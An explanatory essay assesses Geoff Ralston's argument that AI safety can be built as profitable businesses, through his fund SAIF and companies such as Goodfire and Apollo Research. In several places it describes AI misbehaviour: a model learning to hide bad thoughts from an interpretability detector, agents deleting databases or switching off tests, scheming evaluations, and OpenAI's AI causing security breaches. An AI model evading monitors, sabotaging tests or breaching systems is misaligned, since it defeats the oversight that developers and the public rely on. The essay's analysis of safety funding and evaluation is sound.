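# Geoff Ralston's argument that AI safety can be built as profitable businesses

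## What Ralston argues and how his fund works

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways its makers did not intend. Charities, governments and AI companies have paid for most of this work. Geoff Ralston, a technology investor, wants far more of it to come from businesses that sell safety profitably. In 2025 he founded a small venture fund, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF), to back such businesses, and later that year he explained his reasoning in an essay.

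Ralston came to AI safety from startups. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Geoff Ralston* that he helped build Yahoo Mail, was Yahoo's chief product officer until 2006 and ran Lala, a music company that Apple bought in 2009. In 2011 he became a partner at Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives young companies money and coaching in return for shares, and he was its president from early 2019 until the end of 2022.

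Ralston's fears about AI go well beyond faulty products. In *Accelerating Safely*, the post that announced the fund, he wrote that the technology could lead to "devastating, even ultimate harm". In Metacast's June 2025 podcast *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future*, he described AI as a set of entities and not just a tool. TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026) reports that he believes today's systems have minds people only partly understand, that future ones may escape human control, and that the leading AI companies are mostly behaving irresponsibly, some with the best intentions. A fair test of his argument has to consider dangers on that scale as well as whether safety startups can find buyers.

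### The fund and its terms

SAIF opened in April 2025 and invests in early-stage companies. Each receives $100,000 and weekly office hours with Ralston, who helps the founders decide what to build first, find customers and raise more money. He also coaches them on applying to Y Combinator. McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, took this to mean that the fund prepares companies for an accelerator or a first large investment. Ralston would not tell McKay how big the fund was or who else had invested in it.

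At the launch, Ralston asked for companies that would improve information security, help consumers spot disinformation, and give early warning of new pathogens. He also wanted tools for alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs). He hoped for superhuman forecasting systems and software that helps people negotiate treaties. The fund refuses to invest in fully autonomous weapons, according to Superscout's investor directory entry, *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)*.

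SAIF invests through a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", which Carolynn Levy devised at Y Combinator in 2013. The investor pays now and receives shares when the company first sells shares at a negotiated price, in what investors call a priced round. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* explains that the money then converts into shares automatically. Until then, the company pays no interest and has no repayment deadline. Usually the only term to negotiate is the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money will convert.

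In the version that Y Combinator has offered since 2018, the investor's share equals the investment divided by the cap. SAIF invests $100,000 with a $10 million cap, so its share is 1%. Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* specifies that this share is measured after all the SAFE money is counted but before the priced round's new money. If the new investors then pay $10 million for a fifth of the company, SAIF's share shrinks to 0.8%, but the company is worth $50 million, so the stake is worth $400,000, four times what the fund paid. If the priced round instead values the company at only $5 million, the fund's money converts at the lower price and buys about 2%. Y Combinator's *Safe User Guide* warns founders that a valuation below the cap, or too close to it, can leave them with less of the company than they had estimated.

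These terms matter to Ralston's argument because they determine which companies can earn the fund a return. SAIF had invested in nearly 30 companies by August 2026, according to TIME. If each took the standard cheque, the fund has spent a little under $3 million, and its 1% stakes would return that sum only once the companies were worth about $300 million in total, before any dilution. A fund of this kind needs a few of its companies to grow large, so a modest firm with loyal customers might make AI safer for decades and still be a poor investment.

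### The argument in steps

Transformer, a publication about the power and politics of AI, ran the essay in November 2025. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, complains that parts of Silicon Valley treat "safety" as a dirty word and dismiss anyone who worries about AI's risks as a "decel", an enemy of progress. He proposes to change their minds by making safety profitable. He does not lay his reasoning out formally, but it comes apart into five premises:

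1. People and companies adopt a technology widely only when they trust it.
2. Safety creates that trust.
3. Companies that want to see AI adopted will therefore pay for safety.
4. Investors in search of returns will fund the startups that sell it.
5. Philanthropy and regulation alone will not bring safety to the scale that AI requires.

His conclusion is that safety has to become part of the AI economy, as something that companies buy and sell.

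Ralston supports the first two premises with examples from air travel and cybersecurity, and predicts from them that the acceleration enthusiasts want will stall unless someone reduces AI's risks. His argument depends most on the third premise, but he says the least about it. Buyers' trust in an AI system doesn't always match how safe it is. A buyer who cannot inspect the system has to rely on reputation, marketing or a certificate, and a seller can acquire all of these without making the system any safer. Companies also share the industry's reputation. If one company's model causes a disaster, customers may abandon its careful competitors too, and each company is then tempted to rely on the others to protect that reputation.

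To support the fourth premise, Ralston points to new venture funds with the same idea and to SAIF's own investments, which include a company that verifies where AI computations take place and another that writes insurance standards. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory of funders, lists several such funds, but not all of them invest only for returns. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss firm, makes grants as well as investments and aims to reduce suffering. Ralston himself backs another fund, Juniper Ventures. He launched SAIF with his own money and told TIME that he had been willing to "sacrifice dollars on the altar of making a better future". His willingness to lose money for the mission makes SAIF weak evidence that ordinary investors will follow.

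Some figures support the fifth premise, though Ralston does not give them. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* puts venture capital in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, and mentions one startup, Flapping Airplanes, that raised $180 million in a single round. Some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away about $180 million in a year. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that nonprofits depend on a handful of grantmakers for their survival. Comparing total venture capital with grants overstates the case for profit, because the $190 billion covers all AI and only the part that reaches safety products is relevant. The supply of charitable money can also grow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a further $40 billion a year for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving depended on two AI companies' stock-market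 listings. That money would also come from AI profits, but raising it would not require anyone to sell a safety product.

The word "alone" also makes the fifth premise easy to accept, because even someone who thinks we should rely almost entirely on regulation can agree with it.

Ralston then asks whether companies focused on AI safety can become profitable and last, and he answers, "They must." He is stating a need, and he offers nothing further to show that customers will pay to meet it. The world also needs new antibiotics, but large drug companies have abandoned antibiotic research because the drugs earn too little. Ralston is aware of the problem in practice, since one topic of the podcast was why safety startups with a mission still need product-market fit, meaning a product that enough customers want.

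### Aviation

An estimated five billion passengers boarded aeroplanes in the year before Ralston wrote, and he says they did so without a second thought. He attributes their confidence to decades of innovation and meticulous work, but does not mention regulators.

The early history of American aviation supports Ralston's view that trust is valuable, but the industry looked to the federal government to supply it, which counts against his view that businesses can. In the 1920s, growing numbers of unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots were flying. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the Federal Aviation Administration's biography of the first federal aviation regulator, recounts how commercial interests pushed the government to set safety standards. Industry leaders believed that the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action, according to the FAA's history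 of its origins. Some opponents distrusted government interference and others wanted to leave regulation to the states, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. President Coolidge nonetheless signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926.

By the end of that year the new Aeronautics Branch had issued its first regulations. Every aircraft in interstate commerce needed a licence and an identification number. Pilots and mechanics needed licences too, and anyone who failed to apply risked a $500 fine. The Act also made the government responsible for certifying aircraft as airworthy and investigating accidents.

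So the industry's leaders accepted something very like Ralston's first two premises, and they responded by asking for a law. A likely reason is that no single airline, however careful, could persuade the public that flying was safe while careless operators kept crashing.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) credits stricter rules with making flying more than a thousand times safer. In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal accident at each departure, compared with recent odds of 1 in 29 million in the United States or the European Union. The paper's explanation is too simple, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved over those decades, and federal regulators had already been at work for more than thirty years in 1959. Manufacturers and regulators both worked on safety, and the figures don't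 show how much each contributed.

Some of what regulators contributed is hard to imagine as a product, most clearly public accident investigation. An airline that learns why its aircraft crashed has reasons to keep the findings from passengers, rivals and courts. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), aviation deals with this by keeping airlines, regulators and investigators, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, separate from one another. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. European law also requires the industry to report safety occurrences and exchange the information, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats as a possible model for AI. But the paper acknowledges that AI is harder to audit, because its capabilities change quickly and experts disagree more about what to measure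 than they do about an airworthiness standard.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when outside checks weaken. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside auditors of AI companies, notes that organisations naturally present themselves in a good light. Third parties have better reasons to be accurate, if someone manages their conflicts of interest.

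Aviation is also an easy case for the profit motive, because the people who buy tickets are on board and an airline that crashes loses an aircraft, a crew and many future customers. Although an airline's interests are close to the public's, governments still made licences compulsory and added independent investigators. By contrast, an AI company's worst failure could kill people who never bought anything from it.

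### Cybersecurity

Ralston calls cybersecurity the closer parallel, and it is the better of his two examples because companies in that industry sell protection as a product. He calls it a $300 billion industry without giving a source or explaining what the figure counts. A somewhat smaller figure would support his argument just as well, and it is more useful to ask why customers pay for protection.

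Companies often pay for computer security to protect themselves. A manufacturer whose files criminals have encrypted cannot ship its goods, and a bank whose website is down will lose customers. But an insecure machine can also harm strangers, and its owner has little reason to pay to prevent that. In October 2016, attackers took control of many internet-connected cameras and home routers and used them to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. Twitter and other large sites became unreachable for hours. The cameras kept working, so most of their owners had no reason to notice. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people other than those whose decision caused it.

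When companies do pay to protect other people, it is often because a law gives them a reason to. A company that has to announce that it lost its customers' data, or pay a fine for it, bears some of its customers' loss. Ralston allows for this when he writes that companies need the trust of "users, partners, and regulators". Governments therefore created some of the demand he admires in cybersecurity.

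The same division exists in AI. A company that uses AI agents worries that they will leak its data or make expensive mistakes, so it will pay for tools that prevent either. It has much less reason to pay for measures that stop a stranger from designing a pathogen with a similar model. Insurance might narrow the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that insurers have strong financial reasons to price risk accurately, and that their premiums could reflect how safely a company behaves once independent audits give them reliable data. But an insurer will charge only for losses it may have to cover, and a catastrophe could cost more than a company or its insurer could pay.

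### What Ralston concedes

Ralston limits his claim near the end of the essay. He writes that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to oversee them, and that some of the gravest dangers "are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". His examples are existential threats from misaligned systems (AI whose aims diverge from what people want), surveillance so complete that an authoritarian regime could make itself permanent, and the social breakdown that might follow if people could no longer agree on what is real. He calls for public investment, international cooperation and sustained research into alignment and governance to address these dangers.

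That is a large exception, which includes the possibility of "ultimate harm" that he had raised when he launched the fund. The word "purely" still leaves companies a role, and SAIF depends on that role because alignment tools were among the investments it sought from the start. A customer can buy a product for an everyday reason, such as finding out why a model gives wrong answers, and the product can also reduce a risk that nobody is paying to reduce. Whether a product does both has to be judged case by case.

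Ralston's argument has another problem. He tells accelerationists that safety builds trust, which speeds up adoption. But if safety products fix AI's everyday failures and leave its gravest dangers in place, they will help AI spread while those dangers persist. Ralston could reply that AI will spread at much the same pace regardless, so every safety tool is a gain; in the launch post he wrote that whether to accelerate "is no longer the question". That reply is hard to reconcile with his warning that acceleration will stall unless someone reduces the risks. The more adoption depends on safety products, the more those products contribute to the speed at which AI spreads.

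The argument supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. Companies can sell protection at a profit where the buyer bears the loss, or where the law makes the buyer bear it, and they may spread that protection further than donors could. It is uncertain how many of AI's risks meet this condition, and Ralston's own view appears to have shifted. In the essay he listed biological threats among the fields in which SAIF had invested, but in 2026 he launched a nonprofit to help develop a plan that asks philanthropists to pay for defences against them.

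## Four companies that sell AI safety, and who pays them

Ralston's essay names three of the companies SAIF has backed: Lucid Computing, the AI Underwriting Company and Chimera Cybersecurity. All three sell to organisations that want to protect themselves, and his argument works best for customers of that kind. Goodfire, an interpretability company, fits the argument less well. Its tools might one day detect a dangerous model, but most of its known customers want them for other purposes.

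### Location, insurance and defence

Ralston describes Lucid Computing's technology as giving organisations cryptographic assurance of where their AI inference takes place. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Cloud customers usually have to take the provider's word for which data centre does this work, but a location proof can give them evidence. The chip signs a message with a secret key in its hardware, which shows that the message came from that chip. A server at a known place then sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. Timings from several servers narrow the area further.

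The natural buyer is a bank, hospital or ministry that has promised to keep its data inside one country. It has its own reason to pay, because it will have to answer to a regulator if the data goes elsewhere. The same kind of proof could show whether an exported AI chip had moved to a country where export controls forbid its use. But the harm from a smuggled chip falls on the public, and the chip's owner gains little by proving where it is, so a government would probably have to demand the proof or pay for it.

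The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing records with little supervision. Ralston expects the standards to make companies more confident about deploying AI. Such a standard lists what an agent must withstand, such as attempts to trick it into revealing customers' data. An auditor tests the agent, its maker fixes what fails, and an insurer uses the results to decide whether to cover losses the agent causes, and at what price.

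A seller can obtain a certificate without making its system any safer, which is a weakness in Ralston's third premise. The insurer's payment helps with this because an insurer that relies on a lax standard loses money. That does less to keep the standard strict if the body that sets it earns fees from the companies it certifies and bears none of the losses. Credit-rating agencies were in roughly that position before the 2008 financial crisis. The likely buyers are companies that sell agents to cautious businesses, and the businesses that use them. They bear many of the losses from leaks and mistakes themselves, and liability law can make them bear some of their customers' losses too. The arrangement doesn't cover losses too large for any insurer.

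Chimera Cybersecurity sells small businesses an AI-based system that defends against cyberattacks in real time. Such systems generally learn the normal activity on a company's computers and detect departures from it, such as a login from an unfamiliar country followed by a mass download. They can cut off the account before anyone has read the alert. A dental practice with no security staff can't do this for itself, and it bears most of the loss if criminals lock its files.

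Chimera fits Ralston's argument well, but it is weak evidence that AI safety needs a fund like SAIF, because ordinary investors have financed cybersecurity companies for decades. A fund focused on catastrophic risk makes the most difference when it backs something other investors would pass over, and they are most likely to pass over products that prevent harm to others rather than to the buyer.

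### How Goodfire began

Goodfire grew out of an argument much like Ralston's. Eric Ho, one of its founders, spent seven years building RippleMatch, a recruiting company, and left in 2023 because he feared a catastrophe from AI. That December he argued on LessWrong for building safety organisations as for-profit companies, according to a profile of Goodfire by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. He thought they could grow much faster than nonprofits because donations would not limit their growth.

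Based on finance and cybersecurity, Ho guessed that risk and compliance would take a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending. That would be roughly $4 billion to $9 billion of every $100 billion, enough to support large companies. He expected many startups to begin with short-term problems, which would position them to tackle long-term ones.

Even if the guess is right, much of that money won't reduce catastrophic risk. A bank that checks its lending model for bias is spending on compliance, but the check won't reveal whether a more powerful model is deceiving its makers. Ho accepted that companies would mostly pay to monitor mundane behaviour, so his plan depends on a company building tools for that purpose and later applying them to graver risks.

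In June 2024 Ho founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's founding engineer, and Tom McGrath, who had co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $7 million seed round that August. In December the company launched Ember, a service that let customers look inside a language model and adjust it.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers before it produces each word. Goodfire recorded the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's openly released model, and used them to train a simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. This network represents each list as a mixture of a few "features" from a large catalogue. Many of the features match recognisable ideas, such as conciseness or sarcasm. A customer could search for a feature, see when it was active, and turn it up or down to change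 the model's answers. In one demonstration, Goodfire turned down the features related to celebrity, and the model then described Brad Pitt as "a very interesting character" and left out his biography.

Rakuten, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the security-testing company Haize Labs were early partners. According to Contrary Research, the partners reported better scores on safety benchmarks, quicker checks for personal data and new scientific insights.

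Ember's prices suggest that this early business could have earned little. In about August 2025 Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) on a small model and $1.90 on a large one, and it limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who used the large model at that limit for a full year would have paid about $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed 200 such customers to bring in $10 million. Some customers may have negotiated larger contracts, but investors who valued Goodfire at more than a billion dollars a few months later must have expected it to earn its money in other ways.

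### What Goodfire's customers pay for

Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in Goodfire in April 2025, and the AI company Anthropic took part. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists the other investors, including Salesforce Ventures, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Juniper Ventures, the fund that Ralston backs. The directory Superscout lists Goodfire in SAIF's portfolio, but neither announcement names SAIF as an investor.

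Goodfire has raised about $207 million, including the seed round. That money came from investors buying shares, not from customers. The valuation applies the price the latest investors paid per share to the whole company. Goodfire gave no revenue or profit figures with either of the two larger rounds, so outsiders can't tell how much of its costs its customers cover.

Most of the customers and partners Goodfire has named work in science. One is the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from a wide range of organisms. Goodfire's researchers found features inside the model that match known biological structures, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Patrick Hsu, Arc's co-founder, credited Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts. Goodfire has also worked with the Mayo Clinic and with Radical AI, which does materials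 research.

Prima Mente, one of Goodfire's first customers, has a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA. Goodfire's researchers discovered that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). The scientific literature had no data on whether length could help with diagnosis. Prima Mente gained a possible new biomarker and a reason to trust its model, both of which it could want without holding any view about AI catastrophe.

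Goodfire's current platform, Silico, is for organisations that train or adapt their own models. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico breaks a model into interpretable features, so that the customer can see whether a prediction reflects real knowledge or an accident of the training data. It also looks for faults such as undertraining. An AI agent plans and runs further experiments, and the customer can use the results to change the data, the training objective or the model's design. Customers have to request access, and Goodfire lists no prices. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises results including about 30% more viable candidate materials from one model, and interventions about 90 times cheaper than having another language model judge the outputs.

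Customers buy all this mostly for better models and new discoveries, but some of the benefits also count as safety. Goodfire halved the rate at which one language model hallucinated (stated falsehoods as fact), and customers will pay for that kind of reliability because errors cost them money. The tools that reveal why a medical model made a diagnosis may also help show why a more powerful model misbehaved. If so, drug and materials companies will have unintentionally helped pay for safety research. This is the best case for Goodfire as an example of Ralston's idea, though it depends on how well the tools transfer from one use to the other.

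OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire is better evidence that someone will pay for safety itself. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff spent the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion. Seyfferth (2026) covered the news on 16 November in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*. OpenAI announced that month that Goodfire would be one of its outside assessors.

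The breaches had hurt OpenAI, so its interest fits the rule that companies pay for protection when they bear the loss. But safety may not have been the only attraction. A companion piece, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, reports that the two companies discussed an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the research of Nick Cammarata, who left OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. A sale at $5 billion would have given the February investors about four times their money, whether or not Goodfire had ever made a profit.

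### The dispute over training

Goodfire's most contested idea is to use interpretability while a model is still learning. Developers today train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath compares this to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up mirror. He wants to steer the model during training, which he calls intentional design.

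McGrath's example is a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. Each text produces a gradient, a set of small proposed changes to the model. Goodfire can split the gradient into parts and match them to labeled features, so a developer could keep the arithmetic and leave out the pirate voice. Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model learns the voice another way, but McGrath reports that other algorithms avoid this problem. He imagines a language model that reviews every training example and selects, under a written constitution, what the new model should learn from it.

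Many safety researchers think this is dangerous. The LessWrong post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* calls it an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers build a detector for bad thoughts inside a model and penalise the model whenever the detector fires, the model may stop having the thoughts, or it may learn to have them in a form that the detector misses. In the second case, the detector no longer works and the developers have false confidence in the model. The post accepts that choosing among the parts of a gradient is a different procedure, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to avoid this problem.

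Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends this kind of research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. One commenter objects to any plan to help the leading AI companies train on model internals for a fee, because safety researchers need interpretability as a test that is kept out of training. The commenter also can't see how else Goodfire's investors expect to make their money back. Nanda doubts that this is Goodfire's main plan. Based on what Goodfire has told him and which clients it has named publicly, he thinks scientific discovery could be lucrative, or the investors may have made a very speculative bet.

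Goodfire's first answer to the technical objection is an experiment on hallucinations. Its researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect when the model was making something up. They ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and rewarded the model being trained based on the probe's output. That model could not evade the probe just by changing its own activations, because the probe read the copy's. McGrath reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

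His second answer is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. The tools used in training must take little compute, while those used to test a model before release can be slow and thorough. McGrath acknowledges that this is still hypothetical. He also notes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent ideas, so a model that learned to evade one of them might evade several.

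The hallucination result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to deception. Nanda argues that training takes the path of least resistance, so an intervention works best when the model has an easy and acceptable alternative. Instead of inventing an answer, for example, a model can say that it doesn't know. But when deceiving people earns a model more reward, hiding the deception may be easier than giving it up. Nanda worries most about methods that keep retraining the probe, since these may train a model to become unreadable. He also doubts that interpretability has proved itself as a test yet, and he has no lie detector that he trusts. He sees these problems as reasons to do the research.

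Nanda expects building such methods into training systems to be a great nuisance for the leading companies. A commenter under his post estimates it would take a few days. Another expects the companies to use any helpful technique until somebody proves that it makes models hide their thoughts, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

This dispute matters to Ralston's argument because a product could make AI safer for the customer and more dangerous for everyone else. A company that buys a fix for hallucinations benefits at once. If the fix weakens the tests that would have exposed a deceptive model years later, most of the harm will fall on other people, so the company has little reason to check whether the fix does this.

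### What the returns select for

A venture fund will favour safety companies that could become very large, because one success can repay all its investments. A hypothetical example uses SAIF's standard terms and Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation. If a fund invests $100,000 in each of 30 companies for a 1% stake, it spends $3 million. If one company reaches $1.25 billion, the fund's stake is worth $12.5 million before dilution, about four times what it invested in all 30, even if the other 29 fail.

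If the company sells a fifth of itself in each of four later rounds, dilution cuts the fund's 1% to about 0.41%, worth $5.1 million. That single success still returns 1.7 times the cost of all thirty cheques.

An investor who cares only about returns should prefer a company with a 99% chance of failing and a 1% chance of reaching $1.25 billion to one that is certain to be worth $10 million. A 1% stake in the first company is worth $125,000 on average, before dilution. The same stake in the second will be worth $100,000, so the fund will only break even. Dividends wouldn't change this much, because a small firm that paid out $500,000 a year would send a 1% shareholder $5,000, and the fund would need twenty years to recover its investment.

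Venture investors therefore favour products with a very large potential market. Goodfire suits them well because it offers one platform for language, biology and materials models. A firm that made only a detector for deceptive models would have a much smaller market, perhaps just the few companies that train the most powerful systems. It could still be a good investment if each of them paid a great deal, which Ho thought possible for some services that AI companies buy. Otherwise the fund would have to accept a lower return for the sake of its mission, or the founders would have to find a more ordinary use for their detector and hope to keep working on the original one.

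## Apollo Research and the worry that profit bends safety work

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, or covertly working against their developers to pursue unintended aims. In 2023, when Apollo was still a nonprofit, he responded to Eric Ho's case for building safety organisations as companies. Hobbhahn thought profitable safety work was possible but hard, because the need for income can gradually draw a company away from the research that would do the most good, a problem usually called mission drift.

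One of his examples was an evaluator much like his own. Its founders want to test the most advanced models because those are the most likely to be dangerous. They then find that only a few companies build such models, while many more use weaker ones and would pay well to have their own applications tested. If five leading developers each paid $1 million a year and 500 ordinary companies each paid $50,000, the ordinary companies would bring in five times as much revenue, and most of the evaluator's new staff would end up serving them.

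This can happen without anyone giving up the mission. A founder can justify each contract as a way to grow or to subsidise research, and will sometimes be right. But turning back becomes harder because some investors and employees care only about the product. Hobbhahn advised founders to make sure their business would stay compatible with their safety goals when things got difficult, and to take money only from funders who fully understood the mission.

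### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that had housed it as a nonprofit, and becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast and that it expected to struggle to meet this demand as a nonprofit. It also argued that safety tools had fallen so far behind the risks that the work needed to expand greatly.

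The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round. Ralston's fund, SAIF, also invested, as did Juniper Ventures, the other fund he backs. Apollo described its investors as people who understand and support its mission, the condition Hobbhahn had set in 2023. Philanthropy will continue to cover part of the cost of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

The investors' money pays for a separate product team, which builds tools for monitoring and controlling AI coding agents. Such monitors generally read the record of an agent's actions, often using a second model, and raise an alarm or block the next step if the agent tries, for example, to delete a database or switch off a test. Apollo plans to start with companies at the frontier of building or using agents, then adapt the tools for a broader market. Hobbhahn had warned about roughly this route, although he was thinking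 of an evaluator that took it unintentionally.

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of dangerous AI. The board now has three seats, so the other two directors can outvote him, and the two mission directors would still be a minority if it grew to six.

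The new company also bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at an outside firm's valuation, so it was not simply a gift from donors to shareholders. The nonprofit intends to spend its remaining funds on its original mission, for example by supporting research on scheming.

### Looking for drift

Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an evaluation organisation concerned with deceptively aligned AI, which appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. If Hobbhahn's warning applied to his own company, one would expect Apollo to test fewer frontier models and more everyday applications after the conversion.

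So far the public record is evidence against this worry. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with its own pre-release versions. In September, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo Research has also said that it intends to assess whole training runs. Few ordinary businesses would have any use for such a study, which would mean examining a model at several points in its training, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

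But publications are a poor way to detect drift, because research on scheming also serves as advertising for a monitor that might catch it. The drift Hobbhahn described would show up first in how people spend their time. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how Apollo divides its staff and computing power between research and product, and whether its best researchers move to product work when a deadline approaches. Apollo could publish that division every year. Outsiders could also watch whether it still tests a worrying model when nobody pays for the work, and whether it publishes bad news about a customer.

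Less than a year has passed since the conversion, and a newly funded company can put off hard choices for a while. The pressure will be greater when Apollo needs more money and potential investors ask how quickly its sales are growing.

### When the developer controls the access

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally but has not released, and evaluators have to work inside the company to study those models.

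In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, and two for-profits, Apollo and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training.

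Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and temporary workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays the other three. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in established industries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

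Transluce refused payment, but OpenAI still has control over its work. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. It can also ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models Apollo considers most in need of outside scrutiny. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can publicly state which requests OpenAI declined. METR accepted a similar limit for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), letting the participating developers approve which non-public information it could disclose.

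Apollo's terms are comparable. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who distrusts management is unlikely to come forward on those terms.

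OpenAI can also affect when the public learns of a problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay is sensible if a report would show attackers how to exploit a flaw, but a long one could let OpenAI release a model before anyone outside the company has read the criticism of it.

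Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, soon complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, doubt that Apollo can reach a definitive result with so little access.

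The complaint is evidence against the fear that a for-profit evaluator will keep quiet to please a developer, because Apollo hopes to sell monitors to companies at the frontier of agent development, and OpenAI is an obvious candidate. Speaking out may also have been good business, since customers value an evaluator largely for its reputation for independence. That would support Ralston's argument, because a commercial motive would have encouraged Apollo to be candid. But an evaluator has this motive only if it has other customers, or at least other readers, whose good opinion matters more to it than the developer's.

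The developer still chooses its assessors and can pick gentler ones next time. A nonprofit has the same reason to avoid upsetting the developer, because it can't do its work without access. An alarming report about AI agents would also increase demand for Apollo's monitors, a conflict of interest that Transluce, as a grant-funded nonprofit, largely avoids. Readers may therefore have to check Apollo's reports for exaggerated risks as well as omitted ones.

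### What a charter can hold in place

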